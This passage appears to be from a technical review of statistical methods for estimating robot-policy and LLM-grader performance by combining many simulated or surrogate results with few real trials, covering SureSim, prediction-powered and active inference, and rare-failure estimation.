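The intervals come from a betting method by the statisticians Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For each candidate value of the average, a program places imaginary bets on the scores, at odds that would be fair if that value were true. Fair bets have at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by ten, so the method rejects any value whose bets do so. The remaining values form the interval.

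The guarantee assumes nothing about the simulator's accuracy, but it has other conditions:

- The test conditions, paired and unpaired, are independent random draws from the conditions of use.
- Scores have known limits, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success.
- The policy stays the same throughout, and nobody fits the simulator to the paired trials that will correct it.

Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the data, so their intervals lack this guarantee for small samples. Badithela and colleagues tested that method on artificial data with a known average, and its intervals were sometimes narrower than SureSim's. In those cases, the intervals contained the true average less often than they should have as the amount of simulated data grew. A developer with real data couldn't detect this because they wouldn't know the true average.

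### The SureSim experiments

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka Panda robot arm. The first had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for completing the task, with partial credit in between.

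The table gives averages over 100 random selections of 60 paired trials. For the tomato policy, each "trial" is the average of five attempts with one object.

| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional simulated trials | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Average simulated score in the same trials | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
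| Correlation between the two | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

For the tomato policy, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The variances suggest that unlimited simulation could save 48% of the real trials in the first case and 35% in the second. The actual savings were smaller, probably because an interval valid for small samples must allow for rare, large differences that the sample variance may not reflect.

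The third case excluded the starting position where π0 performed worst, and the real robot then succeeded almost every time. The simulator could not predict the few remaining failures, so most of the differences between simulated and real scores came from simulator errors. The variance of these differences was twice that of the real scores, and no version of the method did better than real trials alone.

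The experiments only approximately met the guarantee's first condition. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the additional simulated trials used objects from a separate library. For π0 with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.77 on the library objects and 0.82 on the paired ones. The combined estimate is therefore about 0.78, while the real robot averaged 0.83. If the library objects are harder than those the robot would handle in use, part of that gap is bias that the interval does not account for.

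### From physics simulators to world models

SureSim's simulator calculated movement and contact from physical rules, but the guarantee would also hold for a video world model, as long as developers did not train it on the paired trials. Pairing might be easier, since a world model can start from a photograph of the real scene and needs no 3D models. The additional scenes would still have to come from the conditions in which the robot will be used, which excludes scenes invented with an image editor.

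The 20% to 25% saving may not hold for world models, because it depends on how well the model predicts individual trials. Badithela and colleagues leave measuring this to future work. A world model that shows failures as successes could still save some real trials, as the second simulator in the first table does, but only if it gets most of the other results right.

Developers would also need new paired trials for each policy. In the DreamTrue comparison, Li and colleagues fitted a line to the older world model's predicted success rates: predicted rate = 0.919 × real rate + 0.087. On this line, the world model overestimates the success rate by 8 percentage points for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, but by only 1 point for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Applying a correction measured on the weaker policy to the stronger one would make the stronger one look worse than it is.

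### A failure once in 1,000 trials

Suppose a robot injures someone once in 1,000 trials, in a way that the simulator never shows. The chance that 100 paired trials contain no injury is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If they contain none, every simulated and real result is the same, so all the variances in the large-sample formula are zero, and the formula gives an injury rate of 0% with an interval of zero width.

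A valid 95% interval has to be much wider, running from 0 to about 3% even with a billion simulated trials. By the 3/n rule, 100 real trials without an injury exclude only rates above about 3%. The interval must also include zero, because a robot that never injures anyone would produce the same data.

Showing that the injury rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real trials without an injury, with or without a simulator. Even a robot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 74% chance of completing them without an injury. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) compares several confidence intervals for rare events. The exact interval is wider than the common approximations, but it always reaches the stated confidence.

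A simulator that reproduces some of the injuries helps only a little. If it reproduces half of them and never produces a false one, the difference between the real and simulated results has about half the variance of the real results. Estimating the injury rate to within 10% then takes about 50,000 real trials instead of 100,000. Real trials are still needed to show that the injuries the simulator misses are rare.

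False alarms can cancel even this gain. DreamTrue showed failure in 11 of 96 successful trials. At that rate, the variance of the difference between simulated and real results would be about 100 times the variance of the real results, so the basic method would need about 100 times as many real trials as testing without a simulator. The weighting that Luo and colleagues use would prevent this loss but save less than 1% of the real trials. They say that measuring rare, extreme outcomes is critical for validating a system, but they do not address it.

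### Choosing which real trials to run

Developers can get more from their real trials by running them where the surrogate is most likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this without biasing the estimate:

1. Run the surrogate on all N conditions.
2. Give each condition a probability π of getting a real trial, in proportion to the surrogate's uncertainty about it. Scale these probabilities so that the expected number of real trials fits the budget.
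3. Select conditions at random with these probabilities and run the real trials.
4. Divide each difference Y − f by its π, add them up and divide by N. Add the result to the surrogate's average.

A condition with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts 50 times when it is selected, so on average it counts once. The estimate is unbiased if every condition's selection probability, π, is above zero. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the surrogate's error under each condition. If π is the same for every condition, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference.

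Zrnic and Candès compared the two on existing data, using a model's predictions as the surrogate. For the same interval width, active selection needed about 25% fewer answers in an opinion survey, 20% to 25% fewer protein measurements, and over 60% fewer answers in a study of age and income.

For rare failures, the gain could be much larger. Suppose the robot would fail in 100 of 100,000 conditions, and the developer can run only 1,000 real trials. If the developer picks conditions at random, the trials will include one failure on average, too few for a useful estimate. But if the surrogate's predictions are uncertain for only 2,000 conditions, and all the failures are among them, the developer can test half of those and find about 50 failures. The estimated failure rate would then have a relative error of about 14%. Random testing would need about 50,000 real trials to match that.

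### When the surrogate is confidently wrong

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 failures are among conditions where the surrogate confidently predicts success, each with a π of 1 in 10,000. There is a 99.5% chance that the real trials include none of these failures. The estimate is then about 0.05%, half the true rate, and nothing in the data reveals the problem. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, a single failure counts 10,000 times and raises the estimate to about 10%, or 100 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased but almost always too low, as with importance sampling that misses a failure region.

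To limit this risk, Zrnic and Candès spend part of the budget on conditions chosen at random. If half of the 1,000 trials go to random conditions, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 hidden failures rises from 0.5% to 22%, and each failure found counts only about 200 times. The method still misses all 50 failures 78% of the time. Showing that failures are rare where the surrogate is confident takes as many random trials there as it would without a surrogate.

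Poor uncertainty estimates also hurt active selection when outcomes are common. In the opinion survey, active selection did worse than random selection when the model had learned from only ten answers. Retraining the model as new answers came in fixed this. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label, for tasks such as estimating how many news headlines contain misinformation. GPT-4o was often overconfident, which gave some texts a very small π and made the intervals wide.

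To fix this, they estimate the surrogate's errors from an initial batch of labels, then mix active and random selection, with more random selection when those estimates are unreliable. In their tests, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method alone. However, the initial batch must contain some of the surrogate's errors, and a batch of 500 random trials would have a 78% chance of containing none of the 50 hidden failures.

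### Results with graders and learned simulators

For language models that grade answers, prediction-powered inference is an alternative to the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to combine a few human labels with many of the grader's verdicts without estimating the grader's error rates separately. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people judge single documents but the score applies to a whole query.

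A simpler method may provide most of the gain. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into ten groups by an automatic grader's score, had people label the same share of each group, and averaged the labels, weighting each group by its size. In their main comparisons, adding the best fixed correction based on the grader's scores reduced the mean-squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

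The mixed selection method was also tested on 19 question-answering systems, where people judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. It beat random selection within the same procedure for 18 systems, but beat the simple grouping method for only four. Giving more labels to some groups than to others sometimes helped a lot, but it increased the error when people's judgments varied widely among answers that the grader had scored confidently. When an initial batch of labels was used to decide how to allocate the rest, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

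Robot researchers are also adopting these methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines real trials with simulated scenes reconstructed by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, blurred blobs. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test on a real robot in at most 100 trials. It compares six combinations of surrogate and selection rule.

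Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested whether a learned world model reduces the number of real trials needed to find the best policy. They used a physics simulator of a running cheetah and a walking figure in place of real trials. The world model ranked 45 policies for each task, and its rankings agreed well with the simulator's, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker, where 1 means the same order.

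Ariq and Ahmad then compared policies in pairs from the same starting states. If the world model made similar errors for both policies in a given trial, those errors would cancel out, and a few real trials would be enough to correct the predicted gap between the policies. But the correlation between the errors was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.09 for the walker, so pairing made almost no difference. They attribute this to the two policies soon reaching different states, where the world model makes different errors.

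With eight real comparisons per pair, the method certified a decision in only 13.2% of cases for the cheetah and in none for the walker. Its intervals contained the true gap more than 99.7% of the time, so they were wider than necessary, and a method with narrower intervals might certify more decisions. Even when no decision could be certified, the world model helped to choose a good walker policy when real trials were scarcest. At the largest budget, a method that used only real trials chose better policies.
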